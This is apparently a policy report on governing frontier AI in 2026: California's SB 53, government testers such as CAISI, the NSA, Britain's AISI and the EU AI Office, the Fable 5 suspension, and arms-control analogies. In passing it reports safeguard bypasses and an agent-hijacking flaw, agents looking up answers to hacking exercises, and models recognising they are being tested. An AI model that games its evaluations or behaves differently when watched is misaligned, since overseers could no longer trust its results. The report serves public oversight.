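California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, lets companies design their own safety practices, but large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who raise concerns. An earlier draft would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. Companies only have to disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators.

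The law makes lying costly, in the economists' terms, by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and letting the state seek up to $1 million per violation. A fine of that size is unlikely to deter a large company by itself, and bad publicity and lawsuits may matter more. Duball reports that plaintiffs in a class action over the Hugging Face intrusion cite SB 53 to argue that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by saying the system acted autonomously.

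In the Carnegie report, Ziosi and colleagues see California's law mainly as a way to produce evidence. Legislators may lock in bad rules if they act too early and leave people unprotected if they wait, so they start by requiring companies to disclose what they know. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. But Ziosi and colleagues also conclude that California needs better evaluators and must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

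The definitions explain part of the second problem. Most of the incidents that companies must report involve death, injury or a catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises the risk of a catastrophe. If a model breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone, the developer may not have to report it. Pilots and mechanics report thousands of near misses, and aviation regulators learn a lot from them because crashes are so rare. California's office will learn much less if companies report only disasters.

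Because the law depends on written plans, it has the same limit as the federal pact. The state can check whether a company did what it promised, but it needs its own experts, or independent ones, to judge whether the promise was adequate.

### Regulators that use AI themselves

A regulator might close some of the gap by using AI. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI’s Frontier*, by John Nay and Troy Paredes, recommends that agencies hire more engineers and let AI agents make a first assessment of applications for permits and licences. Lawyers and engineers could also test systematically how well a model interprets the agency's rules. Nay founded Norm Ai, which sells AI for legal and compliance work, and Paredes advises it, so both would benefit if agencies followed the advice. The idea is still plausible, because a model found the flaw in HAWK that human reviewers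 had missed, and an AI agent could read every page a manufacturer submits, even if the manufacturer sends pieces to different offices, as Boeing did.

The tools make mistakes that only an expert might notice. The US Food and Drug Administration introduced an AI assistant called Elsa in June 2025, and within weeks some of the agency's employees told CNN that Elsa had cited studies that did not exist. An agency that bought such a tool because it had no expert reviewers would probably miss an invented study that a reviewer who knows the field could catch fairly easily.

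A further difficulty for an agency that oversees AI companies is that the best tools come from those companies. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that language models tend to rate their own writing more highly than people do, and more highly than other models' writing. A model might therefore judge too leniently a safety report it had drafted for its developer. Using a competitor's model would help, but perhaps less than expected. Elliot Kim and colleagues reported in 2025 that, on one large set of test questions, two models gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time when both were wrong.

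Suppliers can also raise prices, change a model with little notice or learn from an agency's questions what it is investigating. The government can also disrupt an agency's work. An agency that had built its reviews around the two Anthropic models suspended in June 2026 would have had to find a replacement at once.

Agencies can reduce this dependence by running open-weight models on their own computers, which keeps their questions private and prevents a supplier from switching the model off. These models are somewhat less capable than the best commercial ones. Models are safest to use for work whose results are easy to check. Taylor mentions an unreleased OpenAI model that solved ten open problems in mathematics and computer science and produced proofs that anyone can verify by computer within minutes. A regulator could accept such a proof even from a company it did not trust, but very little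 of the evidence about an AI model's safety comes in that form.

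## Who tests frontier AI for governments

No one can formally verify that an AI model is safe, so testers have to run it and see what it does. Developers do most of this testing, and a government that wants more than their word needs its own testers to examine models before deployment. In the United States, CAISI led this work until June 2026, when President Trump gave the NSA a central role. Britain has a larger civilian testing body with no legal powers, while the European Union has strong legal powers but less testing experience.

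### What a tester needs

Testing only the finished product mostly shows how well its safeguards work. To find out what the model could do if someone got around the safeguards or stole the model, testers need a version without safeguards. Developers frequently give CAISI such versions, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement by NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI.

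Testing also takes a lot of computing power, because current models can work on a problem for days. A hundred searches on the scale of the HAWK attack would use up CAISI's annual budget. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised government testers "a significant compute allocation" and technical staff to work alongside them. This would ease the shortage but make the testers depend on a company they are testing.

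Testing staff have to include experts in the dangers being tested, such as hackers and biologists, as well as engineers who can get the best performance out of a model, because a badly prepared test makes a model look less capable than it is. Some of the work needs secure facilities, both because an unreleased model is worth stealing and because the test questions can be sensitive. For example, a list of the hardest steps in making a pathogen would help someone trying to make one.

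The tester also has to choose questions whose answers would change a decision. Many models can find software flaws, so showing that a new one can too is of little use. Officials need to know whether the new model gives attackers anything that existing tools do not. The government and Anthropic disagreed about this in June 2026.

### What a short test can conclude

A short test is better at showing what a model can do than what it can't. If a model fails to break into a test system, for example, the tester may have used the wrong prompt or stopped too early. The American and British institutes warned of this in November 2024, when they published their first joint pre-deployment test, of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They called their findings preliminary because their time and resources were limited.

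Tests of safeguards have a similar problem. Suppose a tester makes 1,000 independent attempts to get past a safeguard and all of them fail. The true success rate could still be about 0.3 per cent, since a safeguard that weak would survive 1,000 attempts about one time in twenty (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). After release, the public might make a million attempts, and about 3,000 would succeed at that rate. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so 0.3 per cent is, if anything, too low.

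CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives an idea of what testers can do in about three weeks. The Chinese company Z.ai released the model on 16 June, and CAISI's 21-page report is dated 8 July. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall abilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its hacking skills were similar to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

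CAISI compares models on a scale where an extra 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task (NIST, 2026). If one model solves half of a set of similar tasks (odds of one to one), a model 400 points higher would solve about 91 per cent (ten to one). The scale is useful for tracking the gap between American and Chinese models, but someone still has to decide at what score a model becomes dangerous.

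In July CAISI also worked with Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) to test Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They concluded that it could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own if someone told it to and gave it initial access to the network. But the simulated network had no active defenders, so the result does not show how K3 would do against a company whose security staff fought back. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that neither K3 nor GLM-5.2 managed a full exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The leading American models managed it in 20 of 41 tasks.

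Short tests are better at finding specific faults. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites on a person's behalf. An attacker who combined the flaws with a trick that hijacked the agent could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

Some models make testing harder by cheating or by recognizing the test. CAISI has caught agents looking up the answers to hacking exercises online, which makes them seem more skilled than they are. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes told testers it thought it was being tested. A model that recognizes a test might behave better than it would in ordinary use, and testers may not be able to detect this in a few weeks.

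### A civilian institute with voluntary agreements

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier companies.

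The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025 and shifted its focus towards national security and competition with China. Its current mandate, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to lead unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, help write voluntary standards, and assess foreign models. It is also meant to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which is hard to reconcile with judging the same companies' products impartially.

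On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its older agreements. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The agreements supported classified testing, and specialists from other agencies could take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. The NSA had belonged to the taskforce since 2024, so it could already contribute its knowledge of hacking to civilian-led tests.

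### The order of 2 June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos Preview model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Trump responded by signing Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests for hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

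Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a planned model is covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The developer and the government choose those partners together. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis. The final version added the Commerce Department to those the lead agencies must consult. The order does not mention CAISI.

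This threshold is based on what a model can do, so better algorithms do not make it outdated as they do a limit on training compute. But it measures only hacking ability, and would not cover a model that could help design a pathogen but was a mediocre hacker. The threshold is also secret, so outsiders cannot judge whether the NSA has set it sensibly. By contrast, GAO could criticise the export limits on computers because officials had published them.

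The Congressional Research Service pointed out other problems. Developers can decline to take part, and the review may be too short to find a serious risk. The order provided no new money. Storing sensitive details of many companies' models in government systems also gives spies a reason to attack those systems.

In August, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA's deputy director wanted to extend the agency's access to every model. The official would not say which companies had joined the programme.

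### Eighteen days without two models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations that used it to defend computer systems.

Three days later the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either version, wherever they lived. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, called the order the first known American use of export-control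 powers for such a purpose.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company later learned that officials were reacting to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code; if so, the order kept nothing useful from attackers.

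The government had some reason to worry. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled people, and said that only safeguards separated it from Fable. Within days of the release, officials learned that someone had bypassed one of these safeguards, and they could not be sure how far the method would go. Since they could not assess the report quickly, stopping access while they found out was reasonable.

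However, the Commerce Department had its own testers at CAISI. Anthropic says CAISI researchers examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". It is unclear whether officials consulted CAISI before sending the letter. The government has published neither the order nor its evidence, so most of the technical account comes from Anthropic, which was losing money while its models were offline.

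Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. At a 1 per cent success rate, someone who tried a hundred times would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic adds that the answers that get through are too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests. The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June. Fable returned worldwide the next day.

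Critics objected mainly to how the government had reached its decision. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the order arbitrary because it was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold. In remarks to Politico quoted by PYMNTS, Saif Khan, an adviser in the Biden administration, said there had been "no hiring of experts that you need to do this work". He called the result an "almost vibes-based system". This description seems fair for June, when the classified tests were still being developed, but it may be less true of later decisions.

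### The NSA loses a supplier

The government was also having trouble getting Anthropic's models for its own use. In March the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" (*Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order*, Arab News, 2026). The two had disagreed over the terms on which the military could use Anthropic's models on classified systems. By 23 June parts of the NSA had lost access to Mythos 5 because of the dispute, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

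Three weeks earlier, Trump had chosen the NSA's director to decide which models had dangerous hacking skills. Now parts of the agency could not use what Anthropic considered the best available model for hacking. Testers need such models for comparison, and the NSA needs them to look for weaknesses in the networks it protects. On 5 June Trump had also told national security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff.

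The Atomic Energy Commission owned its laboratories and the material in them, so it could not lose its bombs in a dispute with a contractor. The NSA uses frontier models that private companies own. It can lose access to them if a company refuses the government's terms or, as in this case, if the NSA's parent department has a dispute with the company. The government can force a company to withdraw a model far more easily than it can replace one.

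### CAISI goes quiet

CAISI was losing influence during the same months. In April the researcher Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, lost the job of director after four days. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna said many people blamed this on the administration's hostility towards Anthropic (Khanna, 2026). Axios reported that the next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The head of NIST, Arvind Raman, has been acting director since.

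On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). In August Khanna asked why officials had blocked reports and removed documents about the testing agreements.

The ban was partial. NIST released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared later that month. Both covered Chinese models, so Americans could read their government's assessments of those but not of the models most of them use. Khanna complained that even the work on Chinese models had narrowed, since CAISI no longer published findings on censorship and propaganda. In its AI Action Plan, the administration had told CAISI to study both.

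According to two former officials cited by ABC News in November, CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared officials might soften findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money. Both could happen, but an informal arrangement makes it hard to find out whether anyone changed a finding and who did it.

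### The case for the NSA

The NSA breaks into foreign networks as part of its job, so it has people who can tell an impressive demonstration from a usable attack. Much of this skill is tacit knowledge, and CAISI would find it very hard to hire people who have it. The NSA also has secure facilities and can compare a model's methods with real attacks that could not be described in a public test.

Secret tests also have a technical advantage. Once a test is public, its questions and answers tend to end up in training data, so later models may do well because they have already seen them. A company also cannot prepare a model for questions it does not know. Even Budd, who was defending CAISI, described the NSA's cybersecurity expertise as "world-class".

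That expertise covers only part of the problem, because hacking skill does little to help a tester judge whether a model could help make a biological virus or would deceive its developer. The NSA would also have the same conflict of interest as with a first look at code-breaking results, because it could use the models it tests in operations against foreign targets. The order allows for limits on how the government uses the models, but nobody outside the programme can see those limits. VandeHei reported that the NSA has also asked companies to pause some of their cryptography research. It would therefore be restricting the companies' work while judging and using their models.

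### The case for a civilian tester

A civilian body can publish its methods and results, which lets other people find its mistakes. It can also help buyers, and Budd mentions CAISI's reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which warned American businesses that might have used the models. ABC News compares this work to the government's car crash tests, whose results anyone can look up. CAISI can also turn its methods into standards, which the auditors hired under the September safety pact will need.

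Congress can more easily oversee a body that publishes reports. Budd and Khanna wrote their letters because reports that people were used to seeing had stopped. If a classified programme lowered its standards, most members of Congress would have no way to notice.

Even before the White House stepped in, CAISI was less open than this argument suggests. It had published reports on only a few of its 40-odd evaluations, and companies could have withdrawn their cooperation if it had published more than they liked. It also has too little money to test every important model thoroughly.

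The two agencies could combine their strengths fairly easily. NSA staff could run the classified hacking tests while CAISI led the rest and published a summary with enough detail for outside experts to judge the methods. The May agreements already allowed for much of this, and Budd asked for the two to work together. The June order also lets agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but officials decide what is appropriate and have little to gain from publishing.

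### A licence by another name

The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) argued that the government now had a licensing system in practice. He pointed out that the public did not know which models the framework covered or who was allowed to see it.

Adam Conner sets out his evidence more fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, the left-leaning think tank where he works. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said publicly that the government had asked it to. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a wider release. Conner thinks OpenAI could hardly treat the request as optional, because it had just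 seen what happened to Anthropic. He concludes that the government decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it.

By mid-July, officials were also choosing which organisations would get early access to new models, according to the CNBC story *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made those choices themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve companies' releases.

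The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A commentary in Just Security adds that the president could not lawfully create such a requirement without a statute, and that the courts would stop an attempt.

Both accounts can be correct. The denial limits what agencies may do under the order, but the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic come from other laws. A developer can ignore the framework and still lose its product to an export order two weeks later. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn their law firm's clients that companies that stay out may also be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts. In the scheme Johansen and Kruck use, the framework's voluntary terms resemble soft regulation,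 and the threat behind them resembles hard regulation.

An ordinary licensing law would give companies more protection than this arrangement does, because such laws normally set criteria, require reasons for a refusal and let the applicant appeal. Conner, one of the arrangement's main critics, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to let presidents restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Anthropic, the company that has suffered most from the arrangement, also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by law.

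### Britain's tester

Britain set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It is part of the government's science department. ABC News puts its budget at roughly $80 million a year, about eight times that of CAISI, its American counterpart. By 2025 AISI had more than 100 technical staff, some of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and could use government supercomputers.

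AISI has no legal power to demand a model or stop a release. Companies voluntarily let it test their models. For example, it helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release. Levi and colleagues nevertheless consider its role more institutionalised than the one the American framework provides.

AISI publishes much more than the Americans do about how it tests. It describes narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, which measure particular hacking skills, and simulated networks in which a model has to plan and carry out a long attack. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which drew on tests of more than 30 models, found that success on apprentice-level hacking tasks had risen from about 10 per cent in early 2024 to about 50 per cent. AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, but this had become much harder. Its experts needed ten minutes for one model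 and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

These results are useful for following progress, but AISI did not name the two models, so customers cannot tell from the report which company has the weaker safeguards. AISI probably left out the names partly because access is voluntary, and a company is more willing to hand over a model to a tester that will not embarrass it.

### Europe's legal powers

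The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the powers that AISI lacks. The Commission can demand documents about any general-purpose model on the European market. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission suspects a systemic risk, it can demand access to the model, including its source code, and run its own tests. It can then require changes, restrict the model or order its withdrawal. It can fine a developer that refuses access or breaks the rules up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

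The scientific panel, which can have up to 60 independent experts, can raise alarms, and the Commission can also appoint its members or other outside experts to test a model. This gives the office access to specialists it could not employ full-time. But most panel members have other jobs, and they may have to raise an alarm before they get access to the model.

The Commission initially set aside about €46.5 million for the AI Office. In 2025 the office had about 125 staff, but they included lawyers, economists and policy specialists, and many worked on other parts of the AI Act. That year it invited contractors to bid for about €9 million of work developing tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of human control. Buying tests is quicker than building a laboratory, but the office still needs staff who can judge the contractors' work. It has not published model tests comparable to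 AISI's.

| Tester | How it gets models | What it can do about a dangerous one | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Voluntary agreements | Advise the developer and other agencies | Since June 2026, mainly results on Chinese models |
| NSA | Voluntary framework | Designate it as covered; other agencies hold the export controls | Almost nothing |
| AISI | Voluntary cooperation | Advise the developer and ministers | Methods, trends and some results on named models |
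| EU AI Office | Can demand access by law | Ask the Commission to restrict or withdraw it, or to fine the developer | Little so far |

AISI could make better use of its experience if it had some of the EU's powers, and having AISI's staff would make the EU's powers more credible. But a body with both might get less candid answers, because engineers talk more freely to a tester that cannot fine their employer, and a company facing a possible fine will send lawyers to the meeting. Europe may therefore get fuller documents than Britain but fewer frank conversations about what worries the people who built the model.

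Both also depend on Washington, because the leading developers are American. The June export order covered foreign nationals everywhere and made no exception for governments. Under its terms, British testers who had helped examine Fable before its release could not have used it afterwards. Conner lists as an open question whether the unpublished framework stops companies from sharing models with other governments. If it does, an American company could face a European demand for access to a model that its own government had told it not to share.

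## How far arms-control history applies to AI

If the United States ordered a model withheld and Europe demanded to inspect it, two governments would be in conflict over a product neither owns. National testing bodies cannot settle such a dispute, nor can they slow a race between the United States and China. People who want governments to agree on limits for AI often look to arms control, where rivals have sometimes accepted restraint. Several scholars have studied that history to learn when such restraint works, and their answers depend a good deal on which cases they examined.

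### What the comparative studies found

In a report for CNAS, a US think tank, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) compared attempts to ban or regulate weapons, from ancient prohibitions to modern treaties, including ones that failed. Their qualitative comparison links success to how desirable and feasible a limit is. Governments want a limit more when a weapon has little military value compared with its "perceived horribleness", which can mean needless suffering, indiscriminate killing or a threat to stability. A limit is feasible when the rule is clear and states can follow it and check that others do. It also helps if few countries have to join.

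Lamberth and Scharre's main example in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* is nuclear and chemical weapons. Most states gave up chemical weapons, even though nuclear weapons are far more horrible, because chemical weapons have much less military value. Rules that people can break by accident also tend to fail. Early in the Second World War, Germany and Britain both held back from bombing cities, until German bombers strayed off target in August 1940 and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and both sides abandoned their restraint. Lamberth and Scharre think that states keep to limits mainly because they fear retaliation in kind, and that it matters little whether a limit is legally binding.

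Military value is the weak point in Scharre and Lamberth's argument because they judge it knowing how each case ended, and a weapon that states gave up tends to look less valuable afterwards. They note that nobody knew the military worth of poison gas before the First World War. Officials are in much the same position with military AI, so the two conditions are probably less useful for predicting how AI arms control will turn out than for explaining past cases.

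Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research institute RAND, compares AI with four technologies:

| Technology | Dangerous? | Dual-use? | Hard for newcomers to develop? | Can governments control the equipment or materials? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | No | Yes | Less so over time | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
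| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The last row describes genetic engineering in 1975, when about 140 scientists, lawyers, journalists and officials met at Asilomar in California to discuss how to continue research that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists had already paused the riskiest experiments, and everyone observed the pause. Vermeer thinks it worked because a small community agreed on a narrow question of safety. Editing human embryos later raised ethical questions and involved more people and money. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies, and other researchers had known about the work but had not stopped it.

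Vermeer concludes that the best approach to governing AI depends on how dangerous it proves to be and how hard it is to develop. Nuclear-style controls would suit AI that is dangerous, expensive and dependent on equipment that governments can monitor. If AI poses little risk, governments could leave it to private standards bodies, as they did with the internet. If it is dangerous but easy to develop, Vermeer prefers shared norms like those in genetic engineering and warns against repeating the attempt to control encryption software. In 2026 both dangerous cases seem to apply, with the second following the first by only a few months. The leading models take enormous resources to develop, but CAISI found that an open-weight Chinese model roughly matched the hacking ability of an American model released four months earlier.

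Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, counted treaties instead. They took 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and sorted them into four levels of oversight:

- **Verified compliance:** an independent body has access and can check what states report.
- **Demonstrated compliance:** states report on themselves and nobody checks.
- **Consultation:** states can raise concerns, but no binding procedure follows.
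- **None.**

The largest group of agreements, nearly 40 per cent, had no oversight. Verification has also almost disappeared from new treaties. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, the New START treaty on American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

Wan and colleagues did this work at a two-day research event in April 2026, and their coding has problems. They count the SALT, INF and START nuclear treaties as achievements of independent inspection, but the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other under INF and START and, according to Lamberth and Scharre, monitored SALT with their own intelligence. Counting new treaties also understates how much inspection still happens, since inspectors continue to visit chemical plants under a treaty from 1993. The great powers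 are making fewer new agreements, but verification as a whole has declined less than the number of new treaties.

### Agreements that never happened

A list of treaties leaves out every agreement that rivals never attempted or abandoned during talks. This selection bias can hide the effect of verification, as an example with invented numbers shows:

| | Cases where a limit would help | Treaties signed | Treaties that held | Success among treaties | Success among all cases |
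|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | 30 | 20 | 15 | 75% | 50% |
| Hard to verify | 70 | 8 | 6 | 75% | 9% |

A scholar who studied only the 28 treaties would conclude that verification makes no difference, although it largely decided whether states signed anything.

Some arms-control talks failed, and others achieved less than the parties had discussed. Neither the Baruch Plan nor the biological weapons protocol of 2001 became a treaty. The test ban of 1963 counts as a success, but the United States and the Soviet Union had been discussing a ban on all tests. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed three inspections a year while Washington wanted seven. The final treaty left out underground tests, which needed intrusive inspection.

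*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026), a preliminary working paper, compares AI with successful arms control on eight dimensions and finds AI less favourable for coordination on most of them. A comparison with successes alone cannot show which dimensions matter, because failed talks may have looked just as promising on them.

Lists of treaties miss some successes too. Lamberth and Scharre include restraint without any formal agreement, such as the superpowers' reluctance to deploy anti-satellite weapons during the Cold War. They also include failures, so their study is better protected against selection bias than the other two. Vermeer chose technologies mainly because influential people had already proposed governing AI the same way, so the study is a good test of those proposals but provides little evidence of how often governance succeeds.

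Better data exist. Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* lists every agreement proposed since 1945, with the dates of any signature and entry into force. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *AMC Data*, the project behind the treaty database that Wan and colleagues used, also covers negotiations. Neither can include deals that diplomats never proposed because they thought them hopeless.

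### Whether anyone could see a violation

Training a large model is easier to observe than much of what treaties have covered, because it takes thousands of chips in buildings with heavy power and cooling equipment. An agreement could require data centres to hand over logs of their chip use. Special hardware might also use cryptography to confirm facts about a training run without revealing the method. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a set amount of computing. This would give each side warning without capping anyone's AI, so governments would have to concede less than under a limit.

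Inspectors would find a finished AI system much harder to check. Lamberth and Scharre point out that an autonomous weapon can look just like an ordinary one, and that its owner can change the software after the inspectors leave. By contrast, inspectors under the INF treaty could tell the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside, by measuring neutrons from their warheads (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). No comparable instrument can show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and methods for reading a model's internal workings don't yet give evidence that all experts would accept.

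When governments can't easily verify what concerns them, they can sometimes regulate something more visible. Several Cold War treaties limited whole classes of missile because it was too hard to verify which ones carried nuclear warheads. States worried about swarms of AI-guided drones could ban all small armed drones. They would lose some weapons they consider acceptable, and the approach offers little help with hacking or with AI that advises commanders in secret.

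The history of verification therefore applies fairly well to training large models and poorly to what people do with them. Even for training, it is becoming less useful, because most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less computing power than California's threshold.

### When inspection reveals too much

A monitor who wants to confirm that a training run stayed below an agreed limit might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how much data moves between them. Daley warns that the answers could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise computing power, which sites do secret work and how a laboratory organises its most valuable process.

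Managed access protects secrets during chemical plant inspections by letting the host cover equipment. It would protect an AI laboratory less well, because analysts can use AI to combine harmless-looking reports with satellite images, electricity use and job advertisements. A government also has to consider what a rival might learn from the same data in five years with a better model.

Daley's central claim is that these difficulties make one another worse. A country that fears spying provides less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter proof, which requires more intrusive monitoring and so increases the fear of spying. Better monitoring technology could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

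Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means designing monitoring to separate the answer to the compliance question from all other information. The inspected country could then audit what inspectors collected and kept. Researchers have reduced leaks of this other information in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that the approach would work against a hostile state.

The argument about the pressures is persuasive, but it does not show that they always prevent agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors into missile sites because they expected to gain more from the treaties than they lost in secrecy. Daley assumes that the United States and China both want a deal, and accepts that a country expecting a lasting lead would have little reason to give its rival any warning. The leading country also has more secrets to lose. If both governments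 feared a surprise enough, they could probably tolerate some leaks, but at present the United States would give up more than China.

### Chips and uranium

Nuclear inspectors can count fissionable material, and advanced chips are the closest equivalent in AI. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce the best chips, and TSMC in Taiwan dominates production. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) suggests that this concentration may make AI's physical infrastructure easier to regulate than that of nuclear weapons. Lamberth and Scharre add that chip controls can work even if some chips get through, because a violator would need so many.

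AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no true counterpart to plutonium or enriched uranium. It cites reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips to China and predicts that Chinese companies will learn to make their own. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate in December 2026 that he now believed smugglers were moving computers containing the company's chips, according to PBS News.

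AI chips differ less from uranium than they seem to. Uranium ore turned out to be common, and the lasting bottleneck was enriching it. Chip factories are a similar bottleneck, and they may also spread over time, as enrichment did.

A more important difference is that a trained model can spread without the chips that produced it. A stolen model is a finished product that takes far fewer chips to run than to train, whereas someone who steals a bomb design still needs fissionable material. In 2023 Meta's LLaMA model leaked onto an internet forum despite the company's attempts to restrict access. Chip controls can delay a rival that trains its own models, but they do little to stop one that has obtained a copy. Lamberth and Scharre therefore want export controls on some trained models as well as on chips.

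### Companies as the owners

The US government owned its atomic bombs and everything needed to make more, so it could negotiate over its own property. In an AI agreement, it would make promises on behalf of companies. Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, worry that companies competing for the lead may undervalue national interests.

Emery‑Xu and colleagues see an advantage in private ownership of AI. States often break treaties, but a company has to obey the law wherever it does business, and even places that lag in technology can fine Google billions of dollars. A government may also let foreigners inspect a company more readily than a weapons laboratory. Emery‑Xu and colleagues doubt this advantage will last, because governments will want more control once they see how powerful AI is. The NSA's wish for access to every model fits this prediction,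 although companies still build the models.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best evidence that governments can write a treaty when private companies hold the technical knowledge, since chemical companies helped design its inspections. But those companies no longer made money from chemical weapons, whereas an AI agreement could restrict the main product of a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. AI companies also resemble the drug companies that opposed biological inspections, because an inspector could leave with a small copy of their most valuable secret.

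### Negotiating while the technology changes

The chemical weapons talks took about twenty years. If algorithms keep becoming six times more efficient each year, even a three-year negotiation may be too slow for a limit on training compute. By the time governments signed, developers could get the same result with about 1/216 of the computing needed when talks began.

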